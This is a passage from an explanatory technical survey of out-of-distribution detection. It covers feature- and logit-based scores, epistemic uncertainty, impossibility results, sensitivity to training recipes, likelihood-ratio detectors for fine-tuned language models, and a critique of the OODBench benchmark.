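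ID data can still reveal some of the irrelevant directions. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier kept only the main directions of variation in the training features, which improved the Mahalanobis score in 50 of 64 comparisons on convolutional networks. Even with this improvement, the score was not among the best detectors on those networks.

### Larger networks, combined scores and added OOD data

Larger networks trained on more data make fewer of these errors. On ImageNet-OOD, the FPR95 of softmax confidence was 83% for a ResNet-18 and 56% for the largest network Li and colleagues tested, a version of DINOv2 pretrained on internet-scale data. Even with that network's features, the oracle's AUROC was below 0.95, and the best of six practical scores did worse.

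Combining a feature-based score with a logit-based one helps only when they fail on different inputs. Li and colleagues put softmax confidence and the Mahalanobis score on the same scale and added them. The sum did better than either score for some networks on Textures, but had no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD. If a network gives an image of a dog the same features as an image of a cat, it also gives them the same logits, because it computes the logits from the features. No combination of the two scores can then distinguish the images.

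Outlier exposure trains the classifier on some OOD data. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with and without it, using images from 597 other classes as the OOD examples. Outlier exposure improved detection on most OOD datasets but not on MNIST. It also lowered accuracy by more than 10% on covariate-shifted data, meaning images of the known classes that came from other collections or were artificially damaged. A developer who wants the system to label blurry photos of dogs correctly may not accept that loss.

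Another experiment added an OOD class. A network learned to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It assigned bottles and cans to the extra class, but often failed to do so with hamsters and mice, which are more closely related to the ID classes. This fits the theory, in which the ideal output for a background class depends on the OOD examples used in training.

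Li and colleagues conclude that new methods should try to estimate directly how likely an input is to be OOD. Calculating that probability with Bayes' rule requires the OOD density and the share of inputs that are OOD, and ID data contain neither. Such a method therefore also needs an assumption about OOD inputs, whether or not it uses a classifier.

### Uncertainty from limited data

Softmax confidence mixes two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the data themselves, as with a weather question too vague to have one right label. Epistemic uncertainty comes from having limited data, which leaves several classifiers that all fit the training set. With a collection of such classifiers, one can separate the two:

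entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of each prediction + disagreement

The left side is the total uncertainty, the first term on the right is the aleatoric part, and the disagreement is the epistemic part. Suppose two classifiers each give "Grim out there later?" a 50% chance of being about rain and a 50% chance of being about wind. The total uncertainty is one bit, all of it aleatoric. For "Is my train delayed?", one classifier might give rain 100% and the other might give wind 100%. The total is still one bit, but all of it is epistemic. A detector that uses only the disagreement would therefore accept the vague weather question and flag the train question. Softmax confidence cannot do this.

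Li and colleagues object that epistemic uncertainty shrinks as ID data accumulate. In the limit, they argue, the data determine a single classifier and the disagreement vanishes on every input, even though OOD inputs still exist. They trained a linear layer to classify airplanes, dogs and trucks from the fixed features of a ResNet-18, and approximated the posterior, the probability distribution over the layer's weights given the training data. As the training set grew, the posterior narrowed and OOD detection got worse, approaching the performance of a single classifier.

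de Mathelin, Deheeger and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Out-of-Distribution Uncertainty Quantification via Weight Entropy Maximization*, reach the opposite conclusion about the limit. A large network can represent many functions that agree wherever there are training data and differ elsewhere, so unlimited ID data need not remove the disagreement outside the support. The earlier example of two worlds with the same English training messages shows this. Someone who gives World 1 a probability of 0.9 and World 2 a probability of 0.1 will never change those numbers, however many English messages arrive. In each world the label of "Ist es windig?" is certain, so the uncertainty about it is entirely epistemic. It stays at 0.47 bits.

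The two conclusions follow from different models. A linear layer has relatively few weights. If the ID features vary in every direction, enough data will determine all of these weights and therefore every prediction, however far the input is from the training data. Li and colleagues' experiment thus shows only that the uncertainty can vanish.

Whether a model's uncertainty is high outside the support of its training data depends on what we assume about how the function continues there. Suppose we model a function with a Gaussian process and know its values exactly on a whole interval. If the correlation between its values at two points is exp(−distance), its variance one unit beyond the end of the interval is 0.86, out of a maximum of 1. If the correlation is exp(−distance²/2), the variance is zero everywhere, because functions from that process are so smooth that their values on any interval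 determine the rest.

In practice, a method must also find the functions that disagree. de Mathelin and colleagues argue that ordinary ensembles find too few of them, because small random initial weights and a penalty on large weights keep all the networks' weights in a small part of the possible range. On the two moons, all the networks in their ensemble divided the plane in roughly the same way, so they agreed in two regions without training data.

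Their own method, MaxWEnt, spreads the weights as widely as it can without raising the training error too much. For a linear model, the standard deviation of each weight is

√λ / a

where a is the typical size of the feature that the weight multiplies and λ is a setting. Suppose λ is 0.01 and two features have typical sizes of 1 and 0.1. The standard deviations of their weights are then 0.1 and 1. For an input with feature values of 1 and 0.1, the variance of the output is 0.02. If the second feature rises to 1, the variance becomes 1.01, about 50 times as large. In a deep network, the same rule makes predictions vary when an input activates units that the training data hardly used. MaxWEnt was among the top three methods in every configuration of a benchmark with more than 30 competitors.

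The formula does not include the number of training examples, so with a fixed λ the spread does not shrink as examples are added. In the linear model, the spread overstates the real uncertainty, because enough data would determine both weights.

Epistemic uncertainty may also be harder to detect in larger networks. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, found that this uncertainty collapses as networks get wider, in image models as well as simple networks. This may be because a wide network already behaves like an average of many smaller ones. If each member of an ensemble is the average of 25 independent networks, the members' predictions vary only a fifth as much as those of single networks. Kirsch recovered some of the lost uncertainty by splitting large networks into varied smaller ones, which suggests that the collapse is partly due to how uncertainty is usually measured.

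Even a perfect measure of epistemic uncertainty would measure only uncertainty about labels, so it could miss OOD inputs. If every classifier that fits the training data labels a certain dog a truck, there is no disagreement to reveal that the dog is OOD. There is also no disagreement about a photograph with an unfamiliar yellow pixel if all the classifiers ignore that pixel, but here the lack of uncertainty is appropriate. Distance-aware models such as SNGP address the dog example by assuming that labels become less predictable farther from the training data. This works only if the dog's features are far from those of the training images, and in Li and colleagues' experiment with cats, the cats' features were not.

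### A single number for each input

All these detectors reduce an input to one number. Zhang and colleagues proved in 2021 that any such score is useless against some OOD distribution. Jaziri and colleagues extended the result to cases where the score often doesn't determine which input produced it. They showed that two distributions, different from each other and from the ID distribution, then have exactly the same distribution of scores as ID data.

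Suppose the weather chatbot receives only four messages, with these invented confidences:

| Message | Confidence | ID distribution | First new distribution | Second new distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will it rain in Leeds tomorrow? | 0.9 | 25% | 50% | 0% |
| How windy is it in Oslo? | 0.9 | 25% | 0% | 50% |
| Do I need a coat? | 0.6 | 25% | 50% | 0% |
| Grim out there later? | 0.6 | 25% | 0% | 50% |

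Under all three distributions, half of the messages have a confidence of 0.9 and half have 0.6, so the AUROC between any two of them is 0.5, even though the two new distributions have no message in common. The proof works the same way for any score, by moving probability between inputs that have the same score.

This failure does not harm the chatbot, because every message in the table is a weather question that it should answer. A related construction is more troubling. If inputs outside the ID support can produce every score that ID inputs produce, we can replace each ID input with an outside input that has the same score. The resulting OOD data share no inputs with the ID data, but AUROC is again 0.5. The dogs that a network labelled as trucks are close to a natural example. This construction does not make detection impossible when the supports are disjoint, because a score that is 1 on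 the ID support and 0 elsewhere would separate the ID and OOD data.

Jaziri and colleagues mainly want to distinguish kinds of OOD data, since a developer might repair a damaged image but collect more examples of a new class. With CIFAR-10 as ID, they used five kinds: adversarial changes, mirror images, blacked-out pixels, butterflies and MNIST digits. The Mahalanobis score had an average AUROC of 0.84, but a classifier given only this score identified the right kind 50% of the time. Combining all the standard scores raised this to 71%, which matched their own method, which computes many statistics with a diffusion model. On ImageNet, their method reached 62% and the combined scores 34%.

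One objection to such proofs is that they concern the worst case. Every score works against some OOD distributions and fails against others, so a developer who knew how likely each distribution was could choose the score with the best average performance. The same objection also applies to learnability theorems. But it does not apply to the experiments by Li and colleagues, who found high error rates on datasets that researchers already use and that nobody designed to defeat a particular score.

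### When the training recipe changes

A more practical reply is that a score can be useful without measuring exactly the right thing. Some detectors reach an AUROC of 0.96 on far-OOD data for ImageNet, and Li and colleagues accept that existing methods sometimes do reasonably well on benchmarks. A developer still needs to know whether those results will hold for a different network.

Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, tested this with 56 ResNet-50 models, all trained on ImageNet but with different training methods. They ran 21 detectors on each model with eight OOD datasets, grouped as near, far, extreme (such as MNIST digits) and synthetic.

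The OOD group explained 34% of the variation in AUROC. The particular combination of network and detector explained another 21%, far more than either the network or the detector did alone. Without the near-OOD group, on which all detectors performed poorly, the combination's share rose to 33%.

Several detectors, including ASH and ReAct, did best or nearly best on the network trained with the original recipe, which is the one researchers usually use to develop and test detectors. Newer recipes often blend training images or soften their labels. Some compress the features and narrow the range of the largest logits, which removes the patterns these detectors rely on. A detector's lead on a standard ResNet-50 may therefore disappear on a more accurate version of the same network.

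Accuracy on the ID classes doesn't reliably predict how well a classifier detects OOD inputs either. Vaze and colleagues found that more accurate classifiers are better at rejecting new classes. But Krumpl and colleagues found that accuracy and detection performance had a correlation of 0.38 up to the original network's accuracy of 76.2%, and −0.08 above it. Most of the less accurate networks had gone through adversarial training, which makes networks more resistant to attacks but less accurate. Li and colleagues similarly found, in 54 networks of various designs, that AUROC rose almost in line with accuracy up to about 75%, but varied much more above that.

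Krumpl and colleagues also checked whether detectors mistake difficult ID images for OOD ones. They calculated AUROC separately for ID images that the network classified correctly and for those it misclassified. GRAM, in the last row of the table, uses statistics from many layers of the network.

| Score | Correct ID images against OOD | Misclassified ID images against OOD | Correct against misclassified ID images |
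|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.907 | 0.677 | 0.848 |
| KNN | 0.891 | 0.840 | 0.632 |
| GRAM | 0.897 | 0.897 | 0.500 |

The first row supports Li and colleagues' argument, since softmax confidence often flags ID images with uncertain labels as OOD. GRAM avoids this error. It detects OOD images equally well whether or not the network classified the ID images correctly, and its scores do not separate correct labels from wrong ones. An ordinary classifier can therefore contain information about unfamiliar inputs that is separate from its uncertainty about labels. But these results are averages that include digits and artificial images, so they do not show that GRAM can detect a new class that resembles a known one.

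If detector rankings depend on the network, measuring the network might help to choose a detector. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tried this with eight measurements of neural collapse, which describe how tightly each class's features cluster and how the classes are arranged. On one type of convolutional network, they learned how these measurements relate to the best detectors, then used that relation to recommend about eight of 22 detectors for another type. The best detector on the list came closer to the best of all 22 than any single fixed choice did, reducing the gap by 55% on near-OOD data and 80% on far-OOD data.

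This comparison favours the list, because a developer would still have to work out which detector on it is best. Random lists of the same length also beat the fixed choice, though by less. On vision transformers and on a separate group of 47 ImageNet networks, random lists did about as well as the recommended ones. The measurements therefore seem to help only when the new network is closely related to those already tested.

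Good results may not carry over to new OOD data, even with the same network. EVA02-L was the best network that Rozumnyi and colleagues tested on existing OOD datasets, with an average FPR95 of 21.2%. On their own benchmark, built from ImageNet's validation images, its FPR95 was 65.0%, so it accepted about three times as many OOD images as a developer relying on the older datasets would have expected. The benchmark's images come from the same source as the ID data, so a detector cannot rely on differences between collections. They may also be unusually hard, because ImageNet's original annotators had given each of them a known label. The best choice of score changed less than the error rate. For all eight networks tested on the new benchmark, a score from the Mahalanobis family was either the best or within 2.3 percentage points of the best.

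## Models trained on web-scale data

Li and colleagues used DINOv2, which had been pretrained on an internet-scale collection of images, as a detector for ImageNet. For such a network, "the distribution that produced the training data" can mean the distribution behind the pretraining images or the one behind ImageNet. A class that ImageNet leaves out may have appeared thousands of times in pretraining, so its images can be OOD relative to ImageNet but not relative to the pretraining data.

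Language models usually go through at least three stages. Pretraining teaches a model to predict text from a huge collection, much of it from the web. Instruction tuning then uses requests paired with good responses, and a further stage often uses people's preferences between responses. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models*, give each stage k its own distribution. An input x is OOD with respect to stage k if it is unlikely under that distribution, for example if

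pₖ(x) < τₖ

where τₖ is a threshold for that stage. They call an input OOD for the model as a whole if it is OOD for any stage that matters to the task.

Wang and colleagues give the example of a coding instruction in an unusual format. Suppose a user pastes half a Python file that ends with the comment "# now sort by date, newest first". Such comments are common in public code, so the request is ID for pretraining. If the instruction-tuning data contain only complete questions and commands, it is OOD for that stage. The model may then know how to sort by date but still respond badly, perhaps by adding more comments as if continuing the file. Wang and colleagues class this as a failure to follow instructions, which calls for a different remedy from a lack of knowledge. Rewording the request as an ordinary question might be enough. That wouldn't help with a question about a library released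 after training, which is OOD for every stage, because the model would need the documentation.

A detector fitted to the instruction data should flag both requests, while one fitted to the pretraining data should flag only the second. An AUROC for either detector is hard to interpret unless the paper specifies which training stage the detector's data came from.

The definition leaves much open, including what makes a stage matter to the task. The threshold is also awkward for text. Any particular long message is far less probable than a short one, so pₖ(x) < τₖ would flag most long requests, however ordinary they were. And someone outside the company that trained the model usually can't apply the definition to pretraining. Wang and colleagues call a stage's distribution fully observable if a representative sample is available, partially observable if there are only summary statistics or an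 unrepresentative sample, and unobservable if there is no sample. Pretraining distributions for commercial models are mostly partially observable or unobservable. Testers may therefore have no sample of the pretraining data, whereas under the disjoint-support model they had a finite one.

### When pretraining included the OOD classes

*Can Pre-trained Networks Detect Familiar Out-of-Distribution Data?* (Miyai, Yu et al., 2023) tests networks pretrained on a known dataset, ImageNet-1K, either with its labels (supervised) or without them (self-supervised). The researchers trained only a new output layer on CIFAR-10, which served as the ID data. ImageNet-30, which has new photographs of 30 classes from the pretraining data, served as familiar OOD data, and iSUN, which has low-resolution pictures of scenes, served as unfamiliar OOD data. The table gives AUROC for softmax confidence.

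| Network and pretraining | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | iSUN, unfamiliar | ImageNet-30, familiar |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, supervised | 90.7% | 0.885 | 0.958 |
| ResNet-50, self-supervised (MoCo v2) | 90.4% | 0.872 | 0.694 |
| ViT-S, supervised | 92.5% | 0.924 | 0.982 |
| ViT-S, self-supervised (DINO) | 92.3% | 0.866 | 0.800 |

The supervised networks did better on the familiar classes than on iSUN, and the self-supervised ones did worse. Miyai and colleagues attribute this to how the features are arranged. Supervised pretraining pulls the images of each class into a tight cluster, which tends not to overlap the regions that the new output layer assigns to CIFAR classes. Self-supervised pretraining spreads the same images out, and some fall inside those regions. Pretraining on a class can therefore make it easier or harder to detect, depending on the pretraining method.

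In both cases, the features contained the information needed to detect OOD data. KNN, which ignores the output layer, had an AUROC of 1.00 on ImageNet-30 with all four networks. Differences in sharpness may explain part of this result, since Miyai and colleagues had to enlarge CIFAR's small images to match ImageNet's. But when the ID data was Food-101, a set of food photographs, KNN still reached 0.998 on MoCo v2's features, compared with 0.687 for softmax confidence.

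They found a similar weakness in CLIP, which was trained on 400 million captioned images from the web. They treated most natural photographs as in-distribution for CLIP. This is plausible, but they had to assume it, whereas they knew which classes the other networks were trained on.

Direct audits of pretraining overlap are rare. For *OpenPatch* (2023), an OOD detector for 3D objects, researchers repeated the pretraining without any class that matched or resembled one in the ID reference examples or the test data. Performance fell slightly, and they attributed most of the drop to the smaller pretraining set. Because they removed overlap with the ID and OOD classes together, the experiment can't isolate the effect of overlap with the OOD classes.

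*Decodable but Not Detectable* offers a less demanding test, but for "OOD" classes that leak into the detector's own ID data. A test set is suspect if a linear classifier that uses OOD labels separates it from the ID data almost perfectly, while the best detector without such labels has an AUROC below 0.65. In a controlled trial, the test flagged 18 of 20 leaks and one of 32 clean splits. It would probably miss a class that leaked only into pretraining, since the KNN results show that a detector can find such a class very easily.

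### A list of classes as the definition of ID

With CLIP, a developer can build a detector without any ID images, an approach called zero-shot OOD detection. In Maximum Concept Matching, which Ming and colleagues proposed in 2022, the developer supplies the names of K classes, and CLIP measures how similar an image is to each name. The detection score is again softmax confidence, but computed from these similarities, each divided by a temperature τ, instead of from logits. The temperature controls how much the softmax values differ between classes.

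Suppose the list is "cat" and "dog", and a photograph of a fox has similarities of 0.22 and 0.24. With τ = 0.02, the score is 0.73, so a detector with a threshold of 0.90 flags the photograph. The developer then adds "fox", with a similarity of 0.30. The score rises to 0.94 and the detector accepts the photograph. Adding the label changed the task, but not the image, the network or the training data.

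The score therefore measures how well an image fits the list, not whether the network was trained on similar images. CLIP's training data surely included foxes, yet the fox is OOD for the first list. A phone released last month would be ID for a shop that listed it, though CLIP's training data could not have included one. A high AUROC in a zero-shot test shows that the score separates listed things from unlisted ones well, but it gives no assurance about inputs that are new to the network. The argument for uniform predictions doesn't apply here either, because it assumed that nothing was known about labels outside R, and CLIP can often name the unlisted object correctly.

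A sample of images can replace the names. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared six pretrained networks without fine-tuning them, using ImageNet-1K as the ID data. DINOv2 with KNN had an average FPR95 of 29.3% on four common test sets and 8.9% on ImageNet-O and NINCO. The figures for SigLIP, a relative of CLIP, were 54.2% and 77.2%, even though the researchers used the best of four scores for the CLIP-type models. They suggest that captions describe images too coarsely to teach fine distinctions. Fine-tuning DINOv2 on ImageNet made detection worse on three of the four common sets.

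### A language model against its own base

Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (a third group with a Zhang at its head), use two training stages at once. They take a pretrained base model and a copy fine-tuned on ID text, and compare the probabilities that the two assign to the same message. With higher scores for ID, as elsewhere here, the score is

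log p_tuned(x) − log p_base(x)

A language model's log-likelihood for a message is the sum of the log-probabilities of its words, each given the words before it. The values for the weather chatbot might be as follows.

| Message | Base model | Fine-tuned model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will it rain in Leeds tomorrow? | −24 | −14 | +10 |
| I'm cycling to York on Saturday, so how windy will it get? | −60 | −42 | +18 |
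| Book a table for two | −16 | −22 | −6 |

The fine-tuned model alone ranks the restaurant booking above the question about cycling, because the booking is shorter. The difference ranks both weather questions above the booking.

This is the logarithm of the density ratio, where the fine-tuned model represents the ID distribution and the base model represents the OOD one. Zhang and colleagues treat the base model as an estimate of all human language. That includes ID text such as weather questions, but mixing ID data into the stand-in for the OOD distribution leaves the ideal ranking unchanged, as it did for contaminated image collections. The method does need the pretraining data to cover OOD text. It flags the booking because the base model learned from pretraining how people book tables, and fine-tuning made such requests less probable.

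The table gives AUROC for the likelihood and the ratio with the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2. The OOD data are sentences from film reviews for 20 Newsgroups, requests outside the chosen intents for SNIPS and CLINC, and spam for the last two rows.

| ID data | Likelihood | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.008 | 1.000 |
| SNIPS | 0.912 | 0.993 |
| CLINC | 0.821 | 0.917 |
| Enron emails | 0.721 | 0.991 |
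| SMS messages | 0.960 | 0.866 |

The newsgroup posts are much longer than the review sentences, which explains the 0.008. On CLINC, a method that also used the intent labels reached 0.982. The ratio did worse than plain likelihood on SMS spam, which is full of deliberate misspellings. Zhang and colleagues point out that these misspellings break their assumption about OOD text, because the base model represents ordinary language. When they fine-tuned the second model on spam, AUROC rose to 1.000, but this relied on knowing the OOD distribution.

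The ratio can also fail on ordinary questions. With a model tuned for mathematics, the ratio for the question alone had an AUROC of 0.13 when the OOD data were general yes-or-no questions. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the questions being short and uninformative. It may also be because developers often tune such models only on the answers, in which case the tuned model doesn't estimate the distribution of questions. Zhang and colleagues then had the model write an answer and computed the ratio for that answer given the question, which raised the AUROC to 0.75. With a model tuned on legal text and the same OOD questions, the ratio for the answer given the question had an AUROC of 0.13, while the ratio for the answer alone had 0.89.

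*Is Fine-tuning Needed?* (2023) measures a text's distance from a sample of ID texts in the features of a pretrained language model. It reports near-perfect detection without fine-tuning when the OOD text comes from another domain. As with DINOv2 and KNN, a text can be far from the ID sample but common in the pretraining data.

### OODBench and its choice of test data

Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026) argue in *OODBench* that a list of classes absent from the training data can't define OOD data for vision-language models, which answer questions about images. Making such a list requires knowing which classes the training data contain. These models learn from loosely captioned web images in which concepts have no clear boundaries, and many models' training data are secret, so nobody can confirm that a class is missing. Collecting very rare objects in the hope that the training data lack them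 gives a test with little practical relevance.

One definition of OOD applies to a pair of an image and an object in it. A pair is OOD if the object has little to do with the image's main subject, like a book on a shelf in a photograph of a living room, or if the object has an unusual form, like a skateboard-shaped cake. The same photograph can be ID for "television" and OOD for "book".

To find such pairs, they ran CLIP and BLIP-2, another model trained on images and text, on labelled photographs from two general collections and two driving datasets. A model flags a pair if its score for the object is below 0.05 or if some other category scores higher. Pairs that one model flags form the simple set, OOD-S, and pairs that both flag form the hard set, OOD-H. People then checked a sample. The benchmark has about 22,000 simple and 18,000 hard items.

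The justification comes from how models like CLIP learn. With ideal training, the score for image x and caption c is

f(x, c) = τ · log(p(c | x) / p(c)) + b(x)

The logarithm measures how much the image raises the probability of the caption. The term b(x) depends only on the image, so it cancels when one ranks categories for a single photograph, but not when one compares raw scores from different photographs against the same threshold. If a photograph shows a cat and a dog, only one of them can have the top score, so the ranking rule flags at least one of the pairs even if both animals are clearly visible.

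Lin and colleagues asked ten models whether the image contains the object, and also whether it does not. Guessing gives 50% accuracy. The models all date from 2024 or early 2025 and are now well behind the best. The table gives accuracy for five of them.

| Model | ID | OOD-S | OOD-H |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.0% | 73.4% | 65.1% |
| Gemini | 91.1% | 71.8% | 63.5% |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 92.7% | 68.7% | 66.3% |
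| InternVL2.5-8B | 91.7% | 72.4% | 58.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.4% | 64.7% | 68.7% |

Lin and colleagues write that every model's accuracy falls from ID to OOD-S (simple) to OOD-H (hard), but Qwen2.5-VL was more accurate on OOD-H than on OOD-S. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised Gemini's accuracy on OOD-H to 73.5% but lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on ID pairs to 78.1%.

These are tests of whether a model answers correctly, so they measure OOD generalisation. No model had the option of flagging an input.

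### Is the definition circular?

Lin and colleagues selected pairs that CLIP and BLIP-2 had trouble matching, then tested other models on them. GPT-4o could in principle have answered every question correctly, so the low scores are a real finding. But models trained similarly to CLIP and BLIP-2 are likely to have trouble with the same pairs, and LLaVA-NeXT, one of the ten tested models, uses a CLIP network to process its images. Replacing one or both selecting models changed the accuracy of four tested models by at most 2.2 percentage points. The replacements had also learned to match images with text, however, so they may have the same weaknesses.

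Two design choices are circular in a stricter sense, because Lin and colleagues used a large drop in accuracy to help decide what counted as OOD. They tried one to four selecting models and settled on two because the tested models generally did worst on the resulting data, which they took as a sign that the data were closest to the true OOD distribution. They also chose the threshold of 0.05 partly because it gave the widest gap between OOD-S and OOD-H for Llama-3.2-Vision, another of the ten.

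Their best independent evidence is an audit of training text. They applied the same selection rules to COCO's training images, which many open models learn from. For 50 such models, they checked whether any caption, question or other annotation used in training mentioned the flagged object in that image. Allowing for sampling error, at most 5% of flagged pairs had a mention for 49 of the models, and at most 2% did for 27. The flagged training pairs were statistically close enough to those from COCO's validation images, which the benchmark uses, to treat the two sets as equivalent.

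The audit shows that the models' training data rarely included text about these objects in these pictures. The pictures themselves were in the training data, so they are ID under a definition based on inputs. The audit also doesn't show that the objects were new to the models, since training data with no text about the book in one living room had text about books in many other images. Lin and colleagues conclude with 95% confidence that the data would be OOD for at least 89% of comparable models. That calculation treats the 50 models as independent, but they come from about a dozen families, whose members often share training data.

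Lin and colleagues could not audit the training text of GPT-4o and Gemini. They instead argue that the data are OOD for these two models because the models' accuracy fell significantly, and by about as much as that of two open models. This argument is circular, because the fall in accuracy is both the evidence that the data are OOD and the result that the benchmark reports. Any sufficiently difficult set of familiar images could produce a similar fall.

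OODBench tried to rule out the possibility that its pairs are simply difficult by using an object detector to build a set of difficult COCO images. Only 206 of the 5,079 hard OODBench pairs from COCO (about 4%) were also in that set. (The paper prints 0.0406%, which is the fraction with a percent sign added.) The two sets also affected models differently. Gemini lost 6 points on the difficult images and 25 on OOD-H, while LLaVA-NeXT lost 33 and 15. So OODBench's pairs are mostly not the ones that are difficult for an object detector, but they could still be difficult for models that match images with text, since such models were used to choose them. Choosing objects by their size in the image, or by how rarely captions in an open dataset mention them, would settle the test set before any model had answered a question.
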